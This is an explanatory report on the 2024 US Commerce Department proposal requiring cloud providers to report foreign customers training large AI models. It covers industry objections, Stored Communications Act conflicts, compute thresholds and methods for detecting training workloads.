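# How cloud providers and tech trade groups objected to AI workload reporting duties

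## The 2024 proposal and who objected to it

On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would also have required them to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Cloud providers and their trade associations objected to both requirements before comments closed on 29 April 2024. Neither requirement has taken effect.

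These companies sell Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), which lets customers rent processing power, storage or networking and run the software they choose on it, including the operating system. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, drafted the rule. Its notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), defined IaaS broadly to include free trials, shared virtual servers, whole physical machines and content delivery networks, but it did not cover foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

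### The two executive orders

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for theft or espionage, and move to new ones before investigators can get the records. Foreign resellers of US providers' services made these hackers harder to trace, since some did not track who their customers were. Trump directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign customers. He also authorised "special measures", which are restrictions on accounts linked to particular foreign jurisdictions or people.

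Section 4.2 of Joe Biden's general AI policy order, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, directed Commerce to require reports from IaaS providers when foreign persons used their services to train certain large models, and to extend the identity checks to customers of foreign resellers. Both orders drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate certain foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) presented the AI order as building on the earlier one.

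Commerce had consulted on the proposal's customer checks in September 2021 and received 21 comments, but it had not held a similar consultation on AI reporting. The order behind the AI reporting duties was only three months old when the proposal came out.

### The AI reporting duty, step by step

The AI reporting duty in Section 7.308 of the proposed rule applied to *covered transactions*, meaning deals by or for a foreign person that lead, or could lead, to someone training a large AI model that might be able to help with cyberattacks. BIS defined such a model partly by its technical characteristics and partly by its ability to help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets or spreading disinformation. The definition did not include a compute threshold, which is a number of training operations above which a model would count. BIS planned to publish the technical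 conditions later, in interpretive rules that it could revise as the technology changed. Organizations that filed comments in April 2024 therefore did so before BIS had finished defining which models would trigger the duty.

BIS gave four examples of covered transactions. In one, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on a US provider's machines. In another, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. The investment is a covered transaction if the investor has reason to believe the credits will go towards training such a model. In the third, a US company is training a model for a foreign client, and the deal becomes reportable when the company realises that the model will meet the technical conditions. The last example concerns hardware housed in someone else's building, where the duty falls on the company training the model, not on the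 building's owner.

A provider had to report once it had *knowledge* of a covered transaction. BIS took the term from its export regulations, where it includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. The government can infer that awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts, so a provider could not protect itself by refusing to look at the information it had. One of the main disputes was over how much of a customer's work a provider can see.

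The provider then had 15 calendar days to file, but the proposal left some doubt about when that period began. Paragraph (a) tied the duty to report to knowledge of the transaction, while paragraph (c) counted the 15 days from either the transaction or knowledge of it. BIS did not specify which date governed when the two differed.

Foreign resellers had the same 15 days to report to their US provider, which had to forward the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. On a literal reading, a reseller that discovered on day 40 what its customer was training could still report on time, but its provider would already be ten days late. Providers also had to make all reasonable efforts to ensure that their resellers complied, and had to suspend any reseller that failed to fix a violation after a warning.

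The first half of each report identified the customer:

- name, address and beneficial owners, up to the ultimate one
- means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access

The second half of the report described the training run. The provider had to estimate the number of computational operations and give the expected start and completion dates. It also had to supply information on "training practices", including what seems to be the type of AI chip, though the wording is garbled. The provider then had to report the policies protecting the trained model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) and any security or insider incident in the previous four years that had led to unauthorised access to weights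 or source code. It had to certify that the whole report was true, correct and complete.

BIS chose to include much of this second half. Biden's order required only two items, the identity of the foreign person and the existence of the training run, and left any others to Commerce. BIS added the questions about training practices, weight security and past incidents, which were among the items that industry attacked most directly.

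After a provider filed a report, BIS could ask for further information about any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", and the provider would have 15 days to answer. It would also have 15 days to correct a report after learning of an error.

Failure to report carried a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations carried a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS expected unintentional failures to result in civil penalties.

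### Customer identification and its exemption

The Customer Identification Program (CIP) was the larger part of the proposed rule, both in length and in the number of customers affected. Each provider would write its own procedures for collecting customers' details, working out which customers were foreign, and verifying the identity of those customers and their beneficial owners. The provider would also keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used, certify its CIP to Commerce every year, and make its foreign resellers run an equivalent one.

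A provider could gain an exemption from these requirements by running an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP), a security programme to spot and act on warning signs of misuse. The Secretary of Commerce would decide whether the programme was good enough, after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and could revoke the exemption at any time.

The exemption did not cover AI reporting. BIS's proposal allowed the Secretary to waive the subpart's requirements "except §§ 7.308 and 7.309", which contained the AI reporting duty and the penalties. Oddly, an exempt provider would no longer have to describe the tools it used to detect large training runs, which was part of the annual CIP certification, but it would still have to report every covered transaction it knew of, including the customer's payment details and beneficial owners. Nearly every trade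 group argued that the ADP is a better tool than the CIP, but that argument does not by itself answer the case for AI reporting.

### The filers

Commerce received 522 submissions, according to *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), a note the law firm Akin Gump published the day comments closed. Some commenters wanted Commerce to abandon the disclosure requirements, and others wanted a narrower rule. Only a handful of the submissions came from the big cloud companies and their associations.

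The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include global cloud companies, asked for the biggest changes of the objectors. Voci (2024), then the Chamber's vice president for cyber policy, urged the government in its filing to revise or rescind Order 13984, and to eliminate the CIP or narrow it sharply. BSA, an association of business software companies, was the most accommodating. BSA (2024) wrote that know-your-customer requirements "can play an important role" if the government aimed them at the most capable models. It still asked for many changes, including the removal of the criminal penalties.

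These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different halves of the rule. The Chamber wanted to eliminate the order on hacking, while BSA praised the aims of the order on AI. They made similar requests about the reporting duty: separate rulemakings for the two orders, a compute threshold such as the 10^26 operations in Order 14110, and an answer to the apparent conflict with the Stored Communications Act (SCA), the 1986 law that restricts what providers may disclose about customers. Neither asked Commerce to drop AI reporting altogether, though BSA wanted foreign customers to do the reporting themselves.

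In a separate filing, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) preferred the ADP to the CIP and argued that Commerce was exceeding its powers under IEEPA. Almost all of the filing concerns customer identification. CCIA objected to the AI reporting requirements in one sentence, saying they were prescriptive and would damage trust in US providers. It also mentioned in passing that the ADP exemption did not cover those requirements.

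In a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), eleven associations also asked the government to rely on the ADP more than the CIP, and to separate out AI reporting so that Commerce could rework it with industry and perhaps limit it to "countries of concern". The signatories included the Chamber, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), the Software & Information Industry Association, and Japanese and German industry bodies. BSA did not sign. The letter is the only statement of ITI's position that searches found.

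CCIA, the Chamber and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) each signed the letter and also filed alone, so there were fewer independent commenters than filings. The Consumer Technology Association (2024), which did not sign the letter, sent its own comments, as did the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) endorsed the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but found "multiple deficiencies" in the proposal's approach.

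Searches did not find the filings of Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, so this account of their positions relies on the trade press. Friedman (2024), in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, reported that AWS asked Commerce to clarify the proposal and argued that it would harm national security by pushing customers towards foreign clouds and less secure machines of their own. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reported a milder objection: Microsoft wanted Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and keep a more targeted set. Both reports concern customer identification, and neither shows what the company thought about section 7.308. Searches also found no filing from Google.

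The trade groups' filings cannot fill these gaps, because an association's filing is a compromise among its members. Microsoft belongs to BSA, but so do Oracle, IBM and dozens of companies whose main business is software, so BSA's arguments are evidence of the association's views rather than Microsoft's.

### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

Akin expected Commerce to follow the comments with a final rule imposing new obligations on providers. On 20 January 2025, before any final rule, Trump issued Executive Order 14148, which revoked Order 14110, the basis for the AI half of the proposal.

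Order 13984 remained in effect. Trump extended the underlying cyber emergency for another year on 24 March 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under that emergency and marks only Order 14110 as revoked. The Federal Register (2026) published the notice three days later, at volume 91, page 15511. The outcome was nearly the reverse of the Chamber's request that the government rescind Order 13984 and repair the reporting rule under Order 14110.

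The status of the proposed rule is less certain. No final rule or withdrawal notice has turned up. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 names three main planned actions for BIS, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. The IaaS rule is not among them, but the list covers only the most important actions, so the omission proves little. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of the department's wider agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list the rule as active, long-term, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers a selection of rules that affect international trade and may have left this one out, though it includes several on information technology transactions, the field of the BIS office responsible for the IaaS rule. The agenda's own entry, under RIN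 0694-AJ35, would show the rule's status.

The proposal is most likely dormant, neither final nor formally withdrawn. If Commerce returned to it, a presidential order would still authorize the customer identification program (CIP) for US providers, but the AI reporting duty would need a new order or some other legal basis.

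## Whether providers can tell what customers are running

At least six of the filings Commerce received in April 2024 objected that the AI reporting duty asked cloud companies for facts only their customers have. A company that rents out 5,000 AI chips knows who is paying, which chips are rented and for how long, but not necessarily whether the chips are training a language model or simulating the weather.

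### What a provider sees

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) contains the fullest inventory of what providers can tell about customers' workloads. Heim, Fist and colleagues, who wanted cloud companies to take on more of this work, compiled it from privacy policies, public data and conversations with large and small providers. The table combines their findings with what the filers told Commerce.

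| Information | Does the provider normally have it? |
|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes, though customers can falsify much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing; customers can hardly alter it |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it |
| Operations used in a training run | Only as an estimate from the rental or from chip readings |
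| Purpose of the job | Only if the customer discloses it or the usage suggests it |
| Code, data, training practices, model capabilities | No |
| Protection of model weights, past security incidents | Generally no |

The filers differed in how firmly they said that providers can see little of what customers run. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) wrote that a provider can normally see only the amount of compute and the type of infrastructure used for a customer's model. Voci's filing for the Chamber gave nearly the same list. The eleven associations were more cautious, writing in the *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that providers "do not readily have access" to customers' training or cybersecurity practices. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made the strongest claim, telling Commerce that providers cannot monitor workloads and so cannot know when a customer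 is training any AI model.

That last claim is too strong for the industry as a whole. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect data on how clusters and machines are behaving so they can understand workloads and tune their services. CCIA told Commerce that leading providers use "blackbox monitoring", which means watching a system from outside, to detect abuse. Spotting a server that is attacking other computers is probably easier than recognising a training run, but it still involves some monitoring of customers' machines. The coalition may still have described its own members accurately, since most of them are small or medium-sized businesses.

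BSA wrote that many providers deliberately restrict their own access to customers' data to keep it private and secure, and that contracts often forbid them to look except in narrow circumstances, as do some local laws. It also wrote that providers lack the technical means to supply some of the required information, without specifying which. The US-China Business Council wrote in *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* that customers keep extremely sensitive material on rented machines and would not do so if the provider could view their work. The council thought it "extremely unlikely" that customers would hand over details of their models for the government. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wrote that its members are not AI companies and probably lack staff who could judge a model even if they saw it.

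Some of these reasons are stronger objections to a regulation than others. A provider can rewrite a contract or hire an expert, at a cost, but it cannot report a theft of model weights from a customer's office if nobody has told it about the theft.

### Knowledge and the words "could result"

The duty applied only to covered transactions that a provider had knowledge of, so a provider that could not see a training run and had no facts pointing to one would have had nothing to report. The US-China Business Council therefore overstated the duty when it told Commerce that providers must know whether a transaction could lead to the training of a covered model.

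In all four of BIS's examples, the American company either has reason to know the purpose from the deal or does the training itself. None involves a customer who opens an account online and pays by card. The objection that providers cannot see what customers are running is therefore weak for large negotiated contracts. These contracts matter most, because a customer who wants ten thousand chips at once will almost certainly have to negotiate for them. Heim and colleagues expected each provider to have only a few customers with enough capacity to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The objection is stronger for self-service accounts, though few of them could train a model that large.

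The wording used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) undercut its examples, however. Biden's order concerned a foreign person who transacts with a provider "to train" a model. BIS widened this to any transaction that "results or could result" in training, and one passage of its preamble extended the duty to transactions that "could allow" a foreign person to train such a model. On that reading, a provider would need to know only that it had sold enough capacity, which it always knows. Another passage described the reports as covering "instances of training runs", which is much narrower, so BIS seems not to have settled which it meant.

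SIIA argued that providers would have to investigate virtually everyone who bought compute, because almost any purchase could at some point result in training. It asked BIS to delete "or could result". That would have removed the most excessive part of the rule's scope, but BIS also wanted the anticipated start date of each run, and a purchase has not resulted in training until the run starts. A test based on the customer's intended use would have fitted both the order and the examples better than either wording.

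BIS also asked commenters which "Red Flags", if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model. If BIS had made a certain volume of chip rental a red flag, ordinary billing data alone could have triggered a report, even if the provider did not know what the chips were for.

The objection largely holds for the contents of the report. A provider may know that a customer is training a model without knowing how the customer protects the weights or what security incidents it has had in four years, yet the provider had to certify the report as complete. Heim and colleagues, who disagreed with the industry on much else, also found that a provider cannot check what code or data a job uses without looking at the customer's own material, and they called that level of access unacceptable. A company training a model for a foreign client, as in two of BIS's examples,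 would know its own training practices but perhaps not the client's security record. In other deals, the provider would have to write the questions into the contract, and SIIA expected that most existing contracts would need renegotiating. The Chamber proposed limiting reports to the amount of compute and type of infrastructure used for training.

### Which models count

Even a provider that could see all of a training run would have needed to know whether BIS's definition covered the model. The definition covered models that could aid malicious cyber activity and either met the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or otherwise had "technical parameters of concern". "Dual-use foundation model" was Order 14110's term for powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security.

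BSA called "technical parameters of concern" imprecise and doubted that a model's number of parameters measures its danger. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the capability test excluded nothing, since even a model that only generates telephone numbers or recombines text could give a criminal some help. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* that a broad definition could lead to reports to Commerce on nearly every foreign party training an AI model.

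BIS partly answered this by suggesting that the conditions in its later interpretive rules might include a specific amount of compute used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. That could have made the definition clear enough, but the coalition presumed from the label "interpretive" that BIS did not intend to invite comments on it.

NetChoice (2024), an association of online businesses, wanted to drop the technical criteria and have providers report known or suspected malicious activity, whether or not it involved AI. This would be simpler to administer, but it would defeat the purpose of the AI half of the rule, because training a model is not itself an attack and the government wanted to know about the model before anyone used it in one.

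Fine-tuning raised a more specific problem. It means training an existing model further, often on a small dataset and with far less compute than the original training. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which plainly includes fine-tuning. If BIS had then defined covered models by their pre-training compute, a foreign company that fine-tuned a very large open model on a few rented chips would arguably have been training a covered model, even though its provider would have seen only a small, ordinary job. SIIA and the Chamber both asked BIS to exclude fine-tuning. Their case is good for small jobs, but a blanket exclusion would also have exempted later stages of training that used a great deal of compute, so a minimum size for the job itself would have been a better fix.

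### Counting to 10^26

The trade groups' main alternative was a compute threshold, for instance 10^26 operations. BSA admitted that this would cover too many customers, because providers cannot tell why a customer wants so much capacity, and would also miss some smaller but powerful models. It still preferred an objective number to the judgements BIS was asking for.

Voci set out a fuller test for the Chamber. A provider would report a foreign customer who used

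1. a specific amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations,
2. on chips in export-control category 3A090.a, which covers advanced AI chips,
3. within a limited period, such as three months, to train a model.

Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 13,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip when Commerce took comments, running at peak speed. Each H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training, or about 7.7 × 10^21 over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Real training runs do not keep chips at peak speed, and at 40% utilisation the number needed rises to about 32,500.

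Heim and colleagues estimated a higher number, around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The same assumptions give about 38,000 at the peak speed used here. Their figure would be right for a chip with a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second, which is roughly a third slower than the speed used here. Very few customers qualify on either estimate.

Without a time limit, a company that rents a steady 1,000 H100s would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 3.2 years at peak, or eight years at 40% of peak, whatever it ran on them. A bank or a film studio could cross the threshold without training any model. The Chamber's stated reason for the limit was that the rule would otherwise catch customers who had used compute over a long period for other purposes.

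The three-month limit also leaves a gap, whose size depends on what the provider counts. A customer training a model on 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 operations after about 146 days, but only 62% of that in the first 90. The run would never meet the three-month test if the provider counts operations performed, but would meet it after 58 days if the provider counts rented capacity. The Chamber wrote of "compute capacity", which suggests the second method. Heim and colleagues call rented capacity the theoretical compute budget, and a provider can calculate it from billing records alone.

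Capacity also varies somewhat with the number format used. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and billing records do not show which format a customer uses, so a workable rule would have had to specify the format. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, concluded that numerical precision is unlikely to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) reliably, because large models have been trained in 8-bit formats.

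The Chamber described its three criteria as the only ones a provider can normally see. But the third ends with the words "to train a model", and providers said they could not observe whether a customer was training a model. The test works if the provider treats very heavy, concentrated use of AI chips as training unless the customer shows otherwise. It would then produce some mistaken reports, which is the overreach that BSA admitted.

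BSA also admitted that a threshold misses powerful smaller models, and this problem has become more serious since 2024. Developers can now get more out of a model by using more compute when it answers, for instance by having it reason at length or try many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design and perhaps 10^24 in another that relies on repeated inference. Every compute threshold the paper surveys counts only training. Providers could count inference as well, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concedes that this would be more intrusive, because providers would have to learn something about what customers were using the compute for.

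### Asking the customer, and checking the answer

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to ask each customer to certify whether its model met the technical conditions. A provider would satisfy the duty by relying on the answer. This deals with the definition problem, because only the customer knows whether its model qualifies, but the foreign hackers whom the rule was aimed at would lie. In arguing for similar protection on identity checks, the coalition cited a broadcasting regulation that lets distributors rely on programmers' certifications unless the distributors knew or should have known that the certifications were false. It did not attach that condition to its proposal on AI models, and without it a provider could accept an answer that conflicted with its own billing records.

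Researchers had already suggested ways to use those records. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which summarises their scheme, notes that it requires no access to customers' data or code. Heim and colleagues published a fuller procedure in March 2024, while the comment period was still open. The provider would list the few hardware configurations large enough for frontier training and collect data on how known jobs behave on them. It would then ask customers using that hardware to declare their purpose, compare the declaration with the usage, and investigate any mismatch.

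Heim and colleagues argued that frontier training has a recognisable pattern, in which tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with one another in regular ways and communicate little with the outside world. They cited a classifier that identified AI workloads of ten model types with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. But they acknowledged that the researchers behind such studies had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high when an error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In July 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed reliable classification from providers' existing data as an open question.

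The evidence has improved since. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine basic readings Nvidia chips already supply, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. None reveals a customer's code or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, the classifier distinguished training from other jobs with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. An earlier system, WAVE, identified types of inference with 87–93% accuracy, but Rahman and Tajdari say it slowed the machines at least twelvefold, so no provider could have run it continuously.

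Even with a false-positive rate of 3%, most of the jobs a classifier flags can turn out not to be training runs. If a provider examined 1,000 jobs, of which 20 were training runs, the classifier would find practically all 20 but would also flag about 30 of the other 980. This problem is much smaller if the provider first checks how much compute each customer has rented. If only a handful of foreign customers have rented more than 10,000 chips, the provider can ask each of them what they are doing and use the classifier to check their answers.

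Customers who disguise their work are harder to catch. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later. The classifier they tested averaged 95.2% accuracy on kinds of disguise that were new to it, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult ones. Splitting a run among several providers also weakens detection, since each sees only part of it.

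Their experiments used machines with at most eight chips, far fewer than the 13,000 or more in the example above. They also assumed that the customer does not control the machine's underlying operating system. That assumption fits a virtual server better than a whole physical machine on which the customer has installed its own system, and the proposed rule covered both. Even so, the coalition's unqualified claim that providers have no way of recognising AI training is hard to defend in 2026, at least for large clusters run by well-equipped companies.

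A provider cannot use such a classifier to learn what a model can do or how well its owner protects the weights. Confidential computing might eventually help with some of this. It uses a sealed area of the chip to let a customer prove a specific fact about a job, such as which tests the model underwent, without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes it for this kind of check, but the customer would have to cooperate, and a chip cannot verify a four-year history of security incidents.

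## Customer confidentiality, trade secrets and legal conflicts

A provider that cannot see how a customer trains a model could ask, but several filers expected customers to refuse. The US-China Business Council expected refusals because the details are "confidential and proprietary". SIIA wrote that the duty would leave providers in an "almost impossible position" because they would have to report facts that they could not force a foreign customer to provide. It added that BIS had not limited "foreign person" to those who might pose a security risk, so a German university would face the same questions as a front company for hackers.

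These two associations came closest to arguing trade secrecy. SIIA called training practices "business sensitive" and expected customers to treat much of the required information as proprietary. Neither used the term "trade secret" or argued that a report to Commerce would make a customer lose its legal protection. BSA relied on confidentiality, meaning the contracts and local laws that restrict providers' access to customers' data. CCIA relied only on public trust.

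The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wrote that resellers guard their customer lists closely and would suffer commercially if they had to share them with the company whose services they resell. The coalition was writing about the CIP, but its objection applies equally to AI reporting, because a foreign reseller would have had to send its US provider the customer's name, contact details and means of payment.

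Section 7.308 would have sent information about an AI developer's training and security practices to the regulator through the developer's cloud supplier. Several of the largest cloud companies also build AI models, so some customers would have been describing their methods to a competitor. Commercial value alone is a weak reason not to report something to a regulator. Drug makers disclose manufacturing secrets to get their products approved, but they give them directly to the regulator.

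### Protection for reported information

The proposed rule did little to reassure these customers. Section 7.308, as reproduced in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* on AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, has no clause on who in government could see a report, what they could use it for or how long Commerce could keep it. The Bureau of Industry and Security let companies mark confidential business information in their comments on the proposal but proposed no such procedure for the reports.

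The closest thing to a confidentiality safeguard was a CIP requirement that providers keep records made under the rule away from third parties, for example by encrypting them. The requirement applied to providers but not to Commerce, and it would not have covered a provider with an ADP exemption, which would have had no CIP.

General federal law would have given some protection. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from public release, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without legal authority. Other provisions in the same part of Commerce's regulations may also have applied. But these laws mainly guard against publication, and a foreign company may worry more about the US government having the information. It may also worry about theft, since records of AI developers' security incidents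 would be valuable to the hackers the rule targeted.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed separate reporting requirements for the development of advanced AI models and computing clusters. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, the bureau asked for comments on how to collect and store the sensitive data it would receive.

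### The Stored Communications Act

The most serious legal objection was that the reports would have been illegal. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, made the case in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, six days before comments closed. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security for 13 years, and before that a federal computer-crime prosecutor. Litt had been general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence under Obama, so the argument did not come only from people used to defending cloud companies. It has four steps:

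1. The SCA covers any "remote computing service", which means a company that offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. BIS's definition of IaaS, which includes "processing, storage, networks", is nearly the same.
2. A company the act covers may not give the government records about a customer unless the government uses a subpoena, court order or warrant, or an exception applies.
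3. The AI report consists largely of such records, starting with the customer's name, address and means of payment.
4. An executive order or a regulation cannot override a statute. Nor does IEEPA help, because it is a general law from the 1970s and courts normally give priority to a later and more specific one.

The first step holds for the big public clouds but perhaps not for everyone the rule covered. An American company that trains a model for a single foreign client, without selling computing to the public, may fall outside the act. The second step also holds, even though the customers are foreign, because the prohibition covers any "subscriber or customer".

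BIS could have contested the fourth step, because IEEPA lets a president require reports about the transactions it covers, which gave the duty some basis in statute. Salgado and Litt answered that Congress could have written an exception into the SCA for emergencies declared by the president but did not. The act's existing emergency exception does not cover renting chips to a foreign company because, as the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) pointed out, it requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

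BSA went through the report item by item and matched each to the legal process the government would need.

| Information in the report | Category under the SCA | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, telephone number, payment details, IP addresses and access times | Basic subscriber information | Subpoena |
| Operations used, dates, training and security practices | Other customer records | Court order |
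| The same items, if they reveal the substance of a communication | Content | Warrant |

The first row is the strongest part of BSA's case because the fields in the report closely follow the statute's list. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought the IP address records might require a court order, which would make the conflict slightly worse. The last row is more doubtful, because a provider's estimate of computing use, calculated from its own bills, hardly counts as the content of a communication.

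SIIA added that continuously logging IP addresses would amount to using a "pen register" (a device that records who is communicating with whom), which is illegal without a court order. This argument is weaker, because providers already log these addresses and the pen-register law has exceptions for operating a service and for users' consent, which SIIA did not discuss.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group with no cloud business to protect, made essentially the same SCA argument as the trade associations. The *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) made it too, on behalf of the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human-rights groups. This is not quite independent confirmation, because the Center cited Salgado and Litt's article, but it shows that the objection was more than a way for companies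 to avoid paperwork.

The Center asked Commerce to drop the reporting duty, limit it to companies the SCA doesn't cover, or explain how the two could be compatible. It also listed steps the government could still take under the act, such as issuing a subpoena in a criminal investigation or a national security letter in a terrorism or counterintelligence case. The SCA therefore allows the government to ask about a particular suspect, but not to require routine reports on every foreign customer who trains a large model.

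The CIP does not have this problem, as the Center acknowledged, because it requires providers to keep customers' records but not to send them to Commerce. The reseller's part of the AI duty probably does not have it either, because the SCA lets a company share records other than content with anyone except a government. A reseller could therefore report to its US provider, but the provider would break the law by forwarding the report to Commerce.

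### Whether customers could consent

A provider may disclose a customer's records if the customer consents, so foreign customers could agree to the reports in their service contracts.

None of these filers explained why relying on customer consent would fail. BSA listed consent among the exceptions and wrote that none of them seemed to fit the proposed rule. The Center for Democracy & Technology stated that the consent exception did not apply, while SIIA and the US-China Business Council dismissed the exceptions as irrelevant. The filers may have meant only that BIS had not told providers to obtain consent, which is true. The definition of a CIP mentions notifying customers that a provider discloses identifying information, but notified customers have not necessarily agreed to the disclosure.

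A consent clause would probably work in a large negotiated contract, because a company renting ten thousand chips has lawyers who will read the terms. BSA itself says a subscriber can also consent to the disclosure of content, so one clause could cover the whole report.

Consent through standard online terms is less likely to hold up. A court might also doubt that consent is real when a federal regulation makes every American provider demand it, since the government would then be using contracts to get information that Congress said required a subpoena. However, the customer would be a business that knew the terms and could rent chips elsewhere.

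A customer in the middle of a contract could refuse to add the clause, and the provider would then have to break either the SCA or the rule. Turning away new customers who refuse might not be enough, because BIS defined a transaction as one "proposed or completed", so a failed deal could arguably be reportable. But the SCA may not protect someone who never became a customer, in which case the provider could report lawfully.

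Neither BIS nor any scholar appears to have published an answer on consent. Salgado and Litt found that the proposal did not acknowledge the SCA, and BIS never issued a final rule, in which it would have had to respond to the comments. The draft rule did create a conflict, but BIS could probably have removed most of it by requiring a consent clause in section 7.308 and giving providers time to amend their contracts. Customers would still have had to be willing to describe their training and security practices.

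### Reporting by the customer

BSA proposed that foreign customers using more than a set amount of compute notify the US government directly, and that the provider only check that they had done so. The notice would cover the amount of compute but not the customer's training methods or security record.

This avoids the main SCA problem, because the act does not restrict what customers disclose about themselves. It also keeps customers' secrets from their suppliers. But BSA did not say what a provider should do when it finds no notification. If the provider tells Commerce, it is disclosing information about a customer, which the act does restrict. The provider would have to refuse service instead, and that refusal would be the main means of enforcement, since Commerce has little power to fine a foreign company with no American assets.

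The customer could also understate its use. The provider's billing records would show at least roughly how much the customer had used, so Commerce could have required the customer to show the provider a copy of the notice before getting access to more chips. BSA's proposal did not include this requirement.

Biden's order required providers to file the reports, so Commerce could not have replaced those reports with customers' own notices unless the order changed. Trump has since revoked the order, and a new order or statute could assign the duty to customers instead.

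BSA suggested that, in the longer term, developers report to their home governments, which would share the information with one another. That would suit allies, but it would give the US government little information about developers in China, whose government has no obvious reason to take part.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since turned to controls on the chips themselves. In November 2026 it announced an interim rule on remote access in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs an export licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule restricts who gets the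 computing power, whereas section 7.308 would have collected information about how customers used it.

### Emergency powers, rulemaking procedure and privacy law

CCIA argued that the proposal went beyond IEEPA in two ways, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition agreed on both. First, CCIA said the proposal reached domestic transactions. IEEPA covers dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, but a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone, including Americans. This objection applies to the CIP. The AI reporting duty covered only foreign transactions that a provider knew about, so it did not require checking every customer.

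CCIA's second argument was that IEEPA does not let the president regulate the flow of "informational materials" across borders. CCIA said BIS would be doing so indirectly, because its definition of IaaS included content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution. These services deliver web pages and direct traffic, and nobody trains a large AI model on them, so this argument also mostly concerns the CIP. A foreign developer could try to extend it by claiming that a trained model is itself information leaving the country, but CCIA did not make that claim.

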